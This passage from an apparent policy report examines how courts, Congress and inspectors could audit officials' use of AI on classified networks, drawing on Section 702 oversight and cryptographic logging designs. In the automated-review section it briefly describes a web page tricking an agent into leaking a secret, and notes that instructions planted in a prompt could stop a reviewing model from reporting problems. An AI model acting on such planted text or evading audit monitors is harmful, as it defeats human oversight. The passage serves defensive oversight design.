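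In 2019 an intelligence officer used a parallel procedure to complain about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it in late September, about six weeks after the officer filed it, once Atkinson had told the committees that it existed and the dispute had become public. It reached Congress mainly because Atkinson was willing to press the point. Trump fired him the following April.

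OpenAI's cleared researchers might not be able to use the urgent-concern procedure, because it is designed for the defence intelligence agencies, which OpenAI's current agreement leaves out. A researcher who came across the 200 profiles at an ordinary military command could still report them to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline. Another law protects defence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about violations of law related to a contract, but it excludes work for the intelligence agencies. None of these laws lets her show the prompts to someone who isn't cleared to see them. A written account of what she saw and when, detailed enough for an investigator to find the log entry, would be safer for her than a printout, which would probably trigger the monitoring software.

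### When the CIA hosted the Senate's evidence

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation is the best guide to how a large review of classified prompts might go. The study began because the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of detainee interrogations in 2005. After the press reported this in 2007, the committee's staff reviewed written cables about the same interrogations, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full investigation.

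The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. It insisted that the committee's staff read them in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it ran. The two sides agreed that the network would include a walled-off drive for the Senate staff, and that the CIA would enter it only for technical administration. CIA contractors read each document before releasing it to that drive.

Under the arrangement, the committee's staff received more than six million pages of records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. The public summary, released in December 2014, concluded that the interrogations had been far more brutal than the CIA had admitted, and that the agency had repeatedly misinformed Congress and the White House. The CIA disputed parts of these conclusions. The study shows that Congress can read highly classified records at length and publish findings that embarrass the agency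 that holds them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA detention and interrogation also shows how much control an agency can keep when it hosts the evidence. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents from the committee's side of the computer network without telling it. The White House held back roughly 9,400 more while it considered claiming executive privilege, which it never formally did. Committee staff found drafts of an internal CIA study, now known as the Panetta Review, that contained some of the same criticisms they had made. The CIA suspected that they had obtained the drafts improperly, and in January 2014 its staff searched the committee's drive.

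Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, made the search public that March. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied that his agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive, and Brennan apologised. The inspector general also found that the agency had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. The department charged no one, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended against disciplining any of the five.

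A committee that wanted to study classified prompts would face the same pressure to work on the agency's network, because the files would be highly classified and too numerous to print. The agency could then see which names the staff searched for, and might learn the committee's theory before the study was finished. If the staff used a model on that network to sort through millions of prompts, the agency would also hold records of their questions to the model. The committee would do better to get a full copy on a classified system that Congress runs, or at least a fixed inventory of the files on the first day, so that it could tell if any disappeared.

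| Reviewer | Right to classified records | How the executive can refuse | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | All department records; subpoenas to contractors | The Secretary can stop an inquiry; the President can remove the inspector general | Contract oversight for Project Maven |
| Intelligence agencies' inspector general | Intelligence agencies' records | The Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry; the President can remove the inspector general | None public on prompts |
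| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism, except covert action | Removing members or leaving seats empty | None known on prompts |
| Congressional committees | Briefings, requests and subpoenas | Delay, executive privilege, declining to prosecute contempt | None public on classified prompts |
| Minority members | Almost none without the majority | Ignoring the request | The Raskin and Garcia letter |
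| GAO | Most agency records; can sue for many | Designating activities as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | AI purchasing; staffing of the responsible AI office |
| Federal courts | Evidence in a case that gets past standing | State secrets privilege; a narrow administrative record | Sworn statements in the Anthropic case, but no prompts |
| Cleared staff | Whatever their job lets them see | Withholding clearance or access; delaying a complaint | None public through official channels |

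## What has outside review of classified surveillance shown?

For more than a decade, judges have supervised officials' searches of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. These searches resemble officials' use of AI on classified networks. They are secret, some of them concern Americans, and a court outside the executive branch hears about the improper ones. This review exposed hundreds of thousands of improper FBI searches and helped to reduce them, but it took years to work and for a decade missed a tool that left no log.

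### Who checks a search

Under Section 702, phone and internet companies must help American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. Analysts at the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search the stored messages without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address.

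The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which staff published while the board had no quorum, describes the rules for these searches. Agencies must record every search term that identifies an American. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving much else. FBI staff must write down those facts and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search. FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers later check the record, which shows the search term, the date, the analyst and the written reason.

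The Justice Department must report any violation it finds to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and also reports violations to Congress. The Chief Justice assigns ordinary federal judges to the court. Each year they decide whether to approve the programme's procedures, based partly on how well the agencies have followed the existing ones. If compliance has been poor enough, the court can "terminate, modify, or limit" the government's authority, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

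If the analyst who profiled 200 citizens worked for the FBI and looked them up in this data, the log should contain all 200 names and her reasons for searching. A Justice Department lawyer would also have to review every search within 180 days. No comparable rule is known to cover the same request when she types it into an AI model.

### Years of improper searches

Early audits found little wrong, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers noticed a growing number of improper FBI searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the rules. Some staff ran long lists of names as a single "batch job", with one reason for the whole list. In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth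 Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The court also criticised the FBI for not making staff record why they were searching for Americans, which the other three agencies already required.

The FBI changed its systems in 2019 to prompt for written reasons for searches, but the violations continued. Rulings declassified in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the people searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims.

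One batch, described in the court's April 2022 ruling, covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to meet the standard. This resembles the case of the 200 profiles. The reviewers could catch the problem because they could compare the list with the analyst's explanation.

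The court kept approving the programme while pressing for reforms. A simple software change in summer 2021 seems to have had the largest effect. The FBI's system had searched Section 702 data unless users opted out, and the change required them to opt in. Searches about Americans fell by 93% between the first and second halves of that year, although one user's very large batches of searches about a Russian cyber threat had inflated the earlier figure. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of the reforms into law. It also required every FBI search about an American to be approved in advance and audited, and barred political appointees from approving certain sensitive searches.

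The Record gives the count for 2021 in this table, and the board's staff give the others. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms about Americans | A change made that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Annual training became compulsory |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff had to write their reason before searching |
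| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required approval and an audit for every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI began counting uses of a filter tool |

By contrast, the other three agencies' combined total rose from about 4,700 in 2022 to about 7,700 in 2025, mostly because of the NSA.

The FBI's error rate also fell. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) reports that about 4.2% of searches failed the legal standard in one set of reviews, which the court had summarised in April 2024. In the latest set, 0.9% failed (171 of 19,364), although one FBI division still had a rate of 11.6%. In the first year under the new law, 98.66% of the FBI's searches about Americans followed all the rules, and most violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, the FBI immediately suspends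 the access of anyone involved in a violation.

Some FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that staff might now be avoiding searches they should run. The board's staff heard similar worries about paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for simple mistakes. The evidence is anecdotal, but an agency that audited prompts this closely should expect a similar reaction. Some officials would avoid using the model, and others might use one that nobody audits.

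### Many overseers, few readers

The 98.66% figure appears in both the inspector general's report and the board's, but it comes from the Justice Department's own audits. The inspector general's team did not independently judge individual searches. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, had a role in approving certain sensitive searches. He declined a voluntary interview, and the inspector general decided not to try to compel one. The programme has many overseers, but the people who routinely read the logs work for the FBI and the Justice Department, both in the executive branch. The FBI's audit office has been short of staff for years, with more than a dozen vacancies.

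The full audit covers only the searches that FBI staff label as being about Americans. In a quarterly report to the court in December 2024, the government counted 2,275 such searches, along with 56 that staff had wrongly labelled as not being about Americans. Justice Department lawyers check a sample of other searches, so they can catch some of these errors, but a false label would be an obvious way to hide a search.

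The FBI's compliance rate can also stay high while the subjects it is interested in change. "Sensitive" searches, which concern politicians, the media, religious organisations and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. That increase would deserve an explanation even if every search had an acceptable written reason.

The court has long relied on the government to report its own violations. In August 2013 *The Washington Post* published an internal NSA audit leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. It recorded 2,776 incidents in the year to March 2012 in which the agency had collected, stored, accessed or shared protected communications without authorisation. Most were unintentional, and the audit covered only the NSA's headquarters and other sites near Washington. Reggie Walton, then the court's chief judge, told the newspaper that the court could not investigate violations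 itself and had to trust that the government's information was accurate. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not receive the audit until the *Post* asked her staff about it.

The court questions the government's account when something in it looks wrong. In December 2024 the government maintained that searches in one NSA system were proper even though they used identifiers chosen under a different legal authority. In March 2025 the judge wrote that the evidence did not fully support this and ordered the government to provide more. The 2024 law requires the court to appoint outside lawyers for each annual review. These lawyers can challenge the government's arguments, but presumably depend on the government for most of the facts.

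### The searches nobody logged

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers reviewing an FBI field office identified a possible problem with a tool called the "participants filter", which the FBI had used since 2014. After running a search, an analyst could choose someone from a list of people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The FBI regarded this as sorting the results of a search it had already logged.

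In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a new search. When the person was an American, the analyst should have given a reason and the system should have kept a record, but neither happened. The surveillance court noted that the department lacked the historical data to tell whether the searches were proper. The FBI switched off the filter, rebuilt it so that each use counts as a search, and switched it on again. The new way of counting could explain part of the increase in searches in 2025. The FBI reported the increase in a letter to Congress but did not explain it, according to The Record.

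The board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the original search had already returned. The Brennan Center (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the official counts for 2024 and 2025 are too low and that nobody knows how much abuse occurred. Both can be right, because the filter gave analysts little new data but let them pick out one American from a long list without recording why.

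The problem seems to have recurred. On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year but objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages. The American Prospect (2026) attributes this to a *New York Times* report and says both the FBI and the NSA use such filters. According to the Brennan Center, the court found that the FBI had another filter and did not track or audit searches made with it.

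The public can't check these accounts because the ruling is still secret. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, and Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reports that the administration missed that deadline in May. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review the court's significant rulings for release. If that limit applies here, it expired in mid-September, but the ruling was still unpublished on 4 December. The public learned about the donors and the first filter from declassified rulings, so a long delay weakens the system of review.

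AI could make the same mistake much easier to repeat. Suppose an analyst runs one approved search, gives the 5,000 messages it returns to a model, and asks which of the Americans in them are planning to attend a protest. Under the Justice Department's reasoning about the filter, that question might count as one new search or many. The software might record it as one prompt or not at all.

### The law has expired, but the searches continue

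Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire, and that the surveillance court keeps its oversight powers in the meantime. The agencies can therefore continue surveillance under those orders until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

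The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden and others oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long sought to require a warrant before officials search for Americans. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably change the programme. Congress had not decided by 18 November.

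A federal trial court has already held that the Constitution requires such a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The defendant could challenge the surveillance because the government was prosecuting him, an opportunity that most people whose names an analyst searches for will never have.

The expiry dates have given Congress considerable leverage. It passed the 2024 reforms as part of a renewal that the intelligence agencies badly wanted. But an agency's general authority to use an AI model has no fixed expiry date, so officials don't need to defend their record to keep it.

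### Britain and the Netherlands

Some European reviewers can inspect an agency's systems directly. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by a senior judge, oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies, the police and other public bodies. Its judges must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, and its inspectors check afterwards how the agencies used them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires agencies to give the judges the information they need and access to the agencies' systems. Inspectors also examine the reasons analysts record for looking at data collected in bulk.

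Even so, IPCO's best-known case began in early 2019 when MI5, the domestic security service, itself reported serious problems with how one of its computer systems stored, copied and deleted intercepted data. The commissioner concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and examined its new warrant applications more closely. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance found serious failings going back to late 2014. MI5's managers knew about the problem before IPCO did, although IPCO had existed since 2017 and had the right to inspect MI5's systems.

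The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, oversees the country's civilian and military intelligence services. Its staff have direct access to the services' systems, so they can look up data without asking officials to select it. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the committee ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept for too long. A temporary law in force since July 2024 also allows it to halt certain ongoing operations.

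| Body | Access to records | Example of what it examined | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Mainly what the government reports | Improper FBI searches and an unlogged filter | Can limit or end the programme |
| Britain's IPCO | Can inspect systems and recorded reasons | MI5's unlawful handling of data, which MI5 disclosed | Can refuse warrants |
| Dutch CTIVD | Direct access to the services' systems | Five bulk datasets kept too long | Can order deletion after a complaint and halt certain operations |

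Direct access would help with Walton's problem, because a reviewer could compare an agency's account with the data. But the reviewer would still have to know where to look. MI5's faulty storage and the FBI's filter were both software problems, and reading a sample of logged searches might not have exposed either. Justice Department lawyers identified the filter while reviewing a field office, which suggests that reviewers need to examine the tools as well as the logs. Neither European body is publicly known to have reviewed officials' prompts to a frontier model.

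### How much of this would work for AI?

The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's past violations. That oversight depended on several conditions, most of which are missing when officials use AI on a classified network.

| Condition | Section 702 | General AI use on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to log | The law requires a record of every search term about an American | Security software may capture prompts, but no general law requires agencies to keep them all |
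| Stated reason | FBI staff write one before searching | No general requirement |
| Clear test | Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence | Depends on the task and the laws that govern it |
| Reader outside the agency | Justice Department lawyers check every FBI search labelled as being about an American | Usually none |
| Power over renewal | The court reviews the programme each year, and Congress sets an expiry date | No equivalent |
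| Publication | The government reviews significant rulings for release | No equivalent for prompts |

Requiring analysts to write down a reason may be the most useful of these to copy. Without a written reason, a reviewer who found the names of 19,000 donors in a log would have had to guess why the analyst wanted them. Even a false reason gives the reviewer something to test and makes it harder for the analyst to invent a better explanation later.

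The board has also judged Section 702 a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because under it the government may not target Americans or deliberately collect messages sent entirely within the United States. An AI model has no such built-in limit. An agency could give it purchased location data, social media posts and the agency's own files on the same people, so weak review of its use would be more dangerous than weak review of Section 702.

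Prompts are also much harder to judge than search terms. A search term may be a single email address, and the reviewer has one main question to answer. Even so, the surveillance court found in 2018 that the FBI and the Justice Department understood the standard differently. More recently, the FBI had an error rate of 5.29% over six months, largely because of one analyst's misunderstanding. Without that analyst's searches, the rate would have been 1.61%.

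A prompt may include a 40-page document, refer to something the user said ten messages earlier, and end with "find anything useful on these people". Such a prompt might be part of a counterterrorism inquiry, a routine background check or an attempt to intimidate critics. A reviewer would often have to read the reply and the rest of the conversation to tell which purpose it served, and different laws could apply to each.

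The volume of AI prompts also makes review harder. The FBI's 2025 total averages about 20 search terms a day, which a small team can check. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, had more than 2 million users in one week. Just one prompt from each would be about 270 times the FBI's total for the year. Classified systems presumably have fewer users, but reviewers would still need to sample prompts or have software select some for them. A classifier can score prompts as they arrive, as Claude Gov's monitor did. By contrast, the FBI lacked the resources in 2025 to introduce near-real-time monitoring of its Section 702 searches within a year.

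It would be more practical to apply the strictest rules only when officials use a model to find or compile information about named Americans. If the model works as an agent, its database searches produce log entries much like the FBI's, with a search term, a time and a user. The software could require a written reason before the agent starts, and a lawyer from another agency could check that reason later. This would cover the 200 profiles if the analyst let the model search the databases. If she copied the data into the prompt herself, the rule would work only if the software detected this or she disclosed it.

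## Could outsiders check classified use without seeing secrets?

A court or a congressional committee could find out that someone deleted a classified prompt without reading the prompt. Cryptography can let someone hold a record without being able to read it, and researchers have built most of the necessary parts, though mainly for companies and their customers. There is no public evidence that anyone has used them to let outsiders check a classified AI system.

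### A fingerprint of the log

The basic tool is a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype that uses a standard hash called SHA-256 and includes a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

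In a toy version small enough to check by hand, a log records only how many people each request names. The chain starts at 500. Each new hash is the previous hash times 7, plus the number of people, with only the last three digits kept.

| Request | People named | Original hash | If someone changes 200 to 2 | If someone deletes request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 503 | 503 | 503 |
| 2 | 200 | 721 | 523 | (gone) |
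| 3 | 1 | 048 | 662 | 522 |
| 4 | 5 | 341 | 639 | 659 |

Every evening the agency sends the last hash, here 341, to a court. If an official later alters or deletes the request about 200 people, the recomputed chain ends in 639 or 659, and the court can tell that the log has changed without learning what anyone asked. A forger could fool this toy version by adjusting other entries until the chain ended in 341 again. SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values, is designed to make that infeasible.

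The check depends mainly on the court's copy of the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, notes that a privileged insider could rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash. The new chain would be consistent, and only a hash stored elsewhere would expose the rewrite. An agency head could order such a rewrite, so the hash has to go to someone the agency doesn't command. It also has to go quickly, because outsiders wouldn't notice a change an official made before the evening's delivery.

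A plain hash of a short entry can reveal the entry's contents. Someone who suspected that an entry contained only a particular name could hash that name and see whether the hashes matched. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this, and cryptographers call the result a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out the two properties a commitment needs: it must reveal nothing about the contents, and its maker must be unable to open it later to show different contents.

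The log can also remain after the text is erased. The aiAuthZ system erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and records each erasure in the chain, which still passes its checks. This is good for privacy, but a court investigating the profiles of 200 citizens might learn only that the entries had existed and that the agency had erased them. The court would also need a rule on how long agencies must keep the text.

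### Checking one entry among millions

With a simple chain, a reviewer has to recompute a long stretch of the log to check one entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one hash, the root, is left. If the log has eight entries, the agency can prove that an entry is in the log by showing that entry and three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Logs of this kind already protect billions of certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

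A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different readers. If the surveillance court and the intelligence committees each received the daily root, they could catch this by comparing the roots they received.

The closest design for secret government work concerns surveillance orders. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public ledger for the sealed orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. A judge would post a cryptographic commitment to each order and the date its seal expires. The police would post a commitment to their request, with a zero-knowledge argument that proves the request matches an order without revealing either. The company would do the same for the data it supplied. Anyone could then spot a request that no judge had authorised, and could press the court to publish an order after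 its seal expired.

Frankle and colleagues tested the mathematics at the scale of the federal judiciary, about 900 judges. Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose ideas inspired the system, called it a "proof of concept" in 2018, according to MIT CSAIL, the team's laboratory. The team was then exploring whether it could develop a prototype with specific judges. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, had proposed related methods for the surveillance court's secret rulings.

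These proofs would be harder to write for AI prompts. A computer can check that the email address in a request matches the one in an order, but it can't easily prove that a prompt like "find anything useful on these people" was lawful.

### Splitting the key

A hash shows whether a record has changed, but an investigator eventually has to read some records. Encrypting them with a split key can prevent anyone from opening them alone.

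Suppose the key is the number 42. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 5x, and give each of three people one point on it: (1, 47), (2, 52) and (3, 57). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

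The hard part is choosing who gets the points. A court, an intelligence committee and the agency's inspector general could hold one each, with any two able to open a record. If the President dismissed the inspector general, the court and the committee could still open records. If all three had to agree, each would have a veto. If executive branch offices held enough points to open the records, a President might be able to order them to do so. The design in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) has this weakness. Telephone companies ignore any request not signed by every participating agency, but this offers no protection if all the agencies collude.

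A split key protects only the copy it encrypts. The analyst's managers may still have her prompts in the application's history or the network's monitoring software, so the key wouldn't stop them from searching for whistleblowers. It also wouldn't stop an official from deleting the encrypted file. The review copy would need to be stored in a second place, perhaps on a classified system that the court or Congress controls.

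### Proving that logging was on

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could change it. Hardware attestation is one way to address this problem. A special processor hashes the software it starts and signs the result with a key that an outsider can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider then compares that hash with the hash of previously inspected software. If they match, the machine started the inspected software, including its logging code.

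Companies already use this technology for AI. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved model, supporting software and standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to tie a safety test to the specific model tested, so that users can later check that they are getting the same model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from this technology below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

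*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to attested logging. It describes CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside protected hardware. Before any data leaves, the software must record what it is sending, to whom and why, in a log that the user can inspect. The data isn't released without confirmation that the entry was logged. In a test on 723 tasks, the team matched all 13,402 requests to outside tools with log entries, and logging slowed the tasks by 0.44%.

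CORDE shows users what has left the system, but an outside reviewer would want to know what officials asked. The same approach could presumably hold back the model's answer until the log had recorded the prompt. Volume shouldn't be an obstacle. One CORDE log handled 877 short entries a second. If 3.4 million officials each sent ten prompts in an eight-hour day, that would average about 1,180 prompts a second, which two such logs could probably handle.

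The processors' location is a bigger problem because they are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access. The survey therefore warns that users must judge the surroundings separately. For a commercial customer, it helps that the chip's maker and the cloud company are different businesses. But a classified data centre may belong to the agency under review, which may employ some of the world's best hardware specialists. Attestation would be more convincing if Congress or the court could also inspect the building.

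Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider won't cheat if its users could notice, because it would lose their trust. That deterrent is weaker for an agency whose staff have no other approved model. Someone trustworthy must also inspect the code and reinspect it whenever it changes. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems.

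### Letting software read first

A separate model could read every prompt inside the classified network and send out only a count or a warning. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works roughly like this for businesses, with OpenAI learning only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out in September. In classified use, the customer is the agency itself, so the warning would have to go to a court or committee instead.

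In one demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a web page tricked an AI agent into leaking a user's secret. A second agent then read the conversation inside the protected hardware and sent the provider a short report on the cause that left out the secret. The data was synthetic, but an inspector general might want a similar report about a real case. The demonstration also shows that text in a record can manipulate a model that reads it, so someone could plant instructions in a prompt to stop the reviewing model from reporting a problem.

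False alarms would be a more routine problem. A network might handle a million prompts a week, of which 40 are improper. A model that caught 32 of those and wrongly flagged one in every thousand proper prompts would produce about 1,030 flags, and only about 3% would be correct. Congress would learn very little from the count alone, so a cleared person would have to read the flagged prompts.

Several agencies could also publish a combined count without revealing their individual counts. Suppose one agency has 7 flags and splits them into 20 and −13, while another has 12 and splits them into −5 and 17. One server adds 20 and −5 to get 15, and another adds −13 and 17 to get 4. Those sums add up to the correct total of 19, but neither server sees either agency's count. Frankle and colleagues designed a version of this for judges, in which the twelve circuit courts run the servers. The individual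 figures stay secret as long as at least one server doesn't share the numbers it receives.

Even small disclosures can add up to a leak. According to Shiina and colleagues, OpenAI's system limits what each review discloses, but the total disclosed over many reviews remains an open issue. For example, a foreign spy who saw a daily count of warnings about one command might guess when that command was busy.

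### How much would a random sample catch?

People can also read a random sample of requests. If a reviewer reads each request with probability p, the chance of missing all k improper requests is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of reading at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 40 improper requests, reviewing 1% of all requests gives a 33% chance of reading at least one, and reviewing 5% gives an 87% chance.

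Those figures assume that the reviewer recognises every improper request. If she recognises only a share r of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pr)^k.

| Share of improper requests the reviewer recognises | Chance of a catch, reviewing 1% | Chance of a catch, reviewing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 64% |
| 20% | 8% | 33% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% |

A reviewer who recognises only one in five improper requests has to read five times as much to do as well as one who recognises them all. This is a realistic worry because prompts are much harder to judge than search terms.

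The chance of catching the analyst with the 200 profiles depends heavily on whether the reviewer recognises her requests. If she splits the work into 200 requests, a 1% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. But each request looks routine, and if the reviewer recognises only 5% of them, the chance of catching her falls to about 10%.

Reviewers would learn more if they read all of a user's requests for the month whenever one of them was sampled. The chance of opening the analyst's file would still be 87%, and the reviewer would see all 200 of her requests together. Picking 1% of users at random would work much worse, because the chance of choosing the analyst would be only 1%.

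The agency must not know in advance which prompts the reviewer will read. It could keep its log as a Merkle tree and file the root hash with the court, which would then choose entries at random. The agency would have to produce those entries, and the reviewer could check them against the root hash to see whether they had been altered since filing.

Reviewing prompts takes a lot of staff. On a network with 2 million prompts a week, a 1% sample is 20,000 prompts. At three minutes each, that would occupy 25 full-time reviewers, and a 5% sample would need 125. Reading a full month of records would add to that. Reviewers could reduce the work by concentrating the sample on systems that search data about Americans.

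### Who would do the reading?

People who check classified usage records need security clearances and an employer outside the executive branch. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff, secure computers and separate majority and minority teams. Its main job would be to assess AI systems before Congress approved them, but a similar office could read samples of usage records afterwards. Separate teams would make it harder for a majority protecting its own President to hide a problem from the other party, though they would also give each party a chance to leak classified information.

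Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that the law require comprehensive logging of government AI use and make the logs federal records. That would close the gap in the National Archives' guidance, which lets an agency treat many prompts as non-records. It also proposes that software send suspicious cases to congressional committees or to courts like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and that GAO have more capacity to audit AI in national security.

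A court would be more insulated from elections than a committee, but it would be slower, and judges are used to deciding cases that someone brings them. It might make sense to give the court the daily hashes and the lottery, and have Congress's staff do the reading.

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promised government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. The company also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind an official decision. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence. These are plans for the next year, and the announcement doesn't name any court or committee that has agreed to take part.

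OpenAI adds that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". In February, it said that its own staff and software would let it "independently verify" that the Department of War stayed within OpenAI's red lines. Both statements can be true, because enforcing a contract is different from overseeing a government. But the public probably can't rely on OpenAI to review the government's use on its behalf.

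A reviewer who uses OpenAI's tools to examine how OpenAI's models are used would also depend on the company under scrutiny. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that GAO and Congress's other support agencies could develop and maintain their own AI tools.

Letting outsiders work inside a secure site has a recent commercial precedent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot with four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. They assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems under agreed rules for settling disputes and publishing results. OpenAI invited them, and they aren't there to read customers' prompts.

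### Alarms that ring when they stop

An agency should have to alert an outside body whenever someone disables logging, shortens how long the system keeps records, or loosens a safety filter. The alert can be as brief as "logging disabled, system 14, 02:10", which reveals nothing about an operation.

An official who can turn off logging may also be able to turn off the alert. But the court expects the hash every evening, so if it doesn't arrive, the court knows something is wrong without anyone having to report it. The cause may be a power cut, but the agency would have to explain the missing hash.

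Getting an explanation could be harder than getting a notice that logging has stopped. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines a plan to notify legislatures within 72 hours when officials authorise certain autonomous systems. It finds that in several countries the laws that give oversight bodies access to secrets also bar them from information about particular operations. A notice that logging has stopped might fall outside such an exclusion because it concerns a computer system, but a committee's question about what the system was doing at the time would probably fall within it.

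### What people have built

| Design | What exists | What is missing for classified use |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | Prototypes for AI; wide use for website certificates | An agency that sends the hashes to a court or Congress |
| Split keys | Established mathematics; published protocols | Keyholders outside the executive branch |
| Attestation | Commercial services that identify the model and software | Independent inspection of the code and the building |
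| Logging before release | The CORDE prototype | A version for officials' prompts |
| Automated review | OpenAI's system for businesses, first tested with early customers | A recipient outside the agency |
| Random sampling by cleared staff | The arithmetic, and audits of surveillance searches | The staff, and a right to choose the sample |
| Alerts to an outside body | Commercial rules that detect disabled logging | A legal duty to send the alert |

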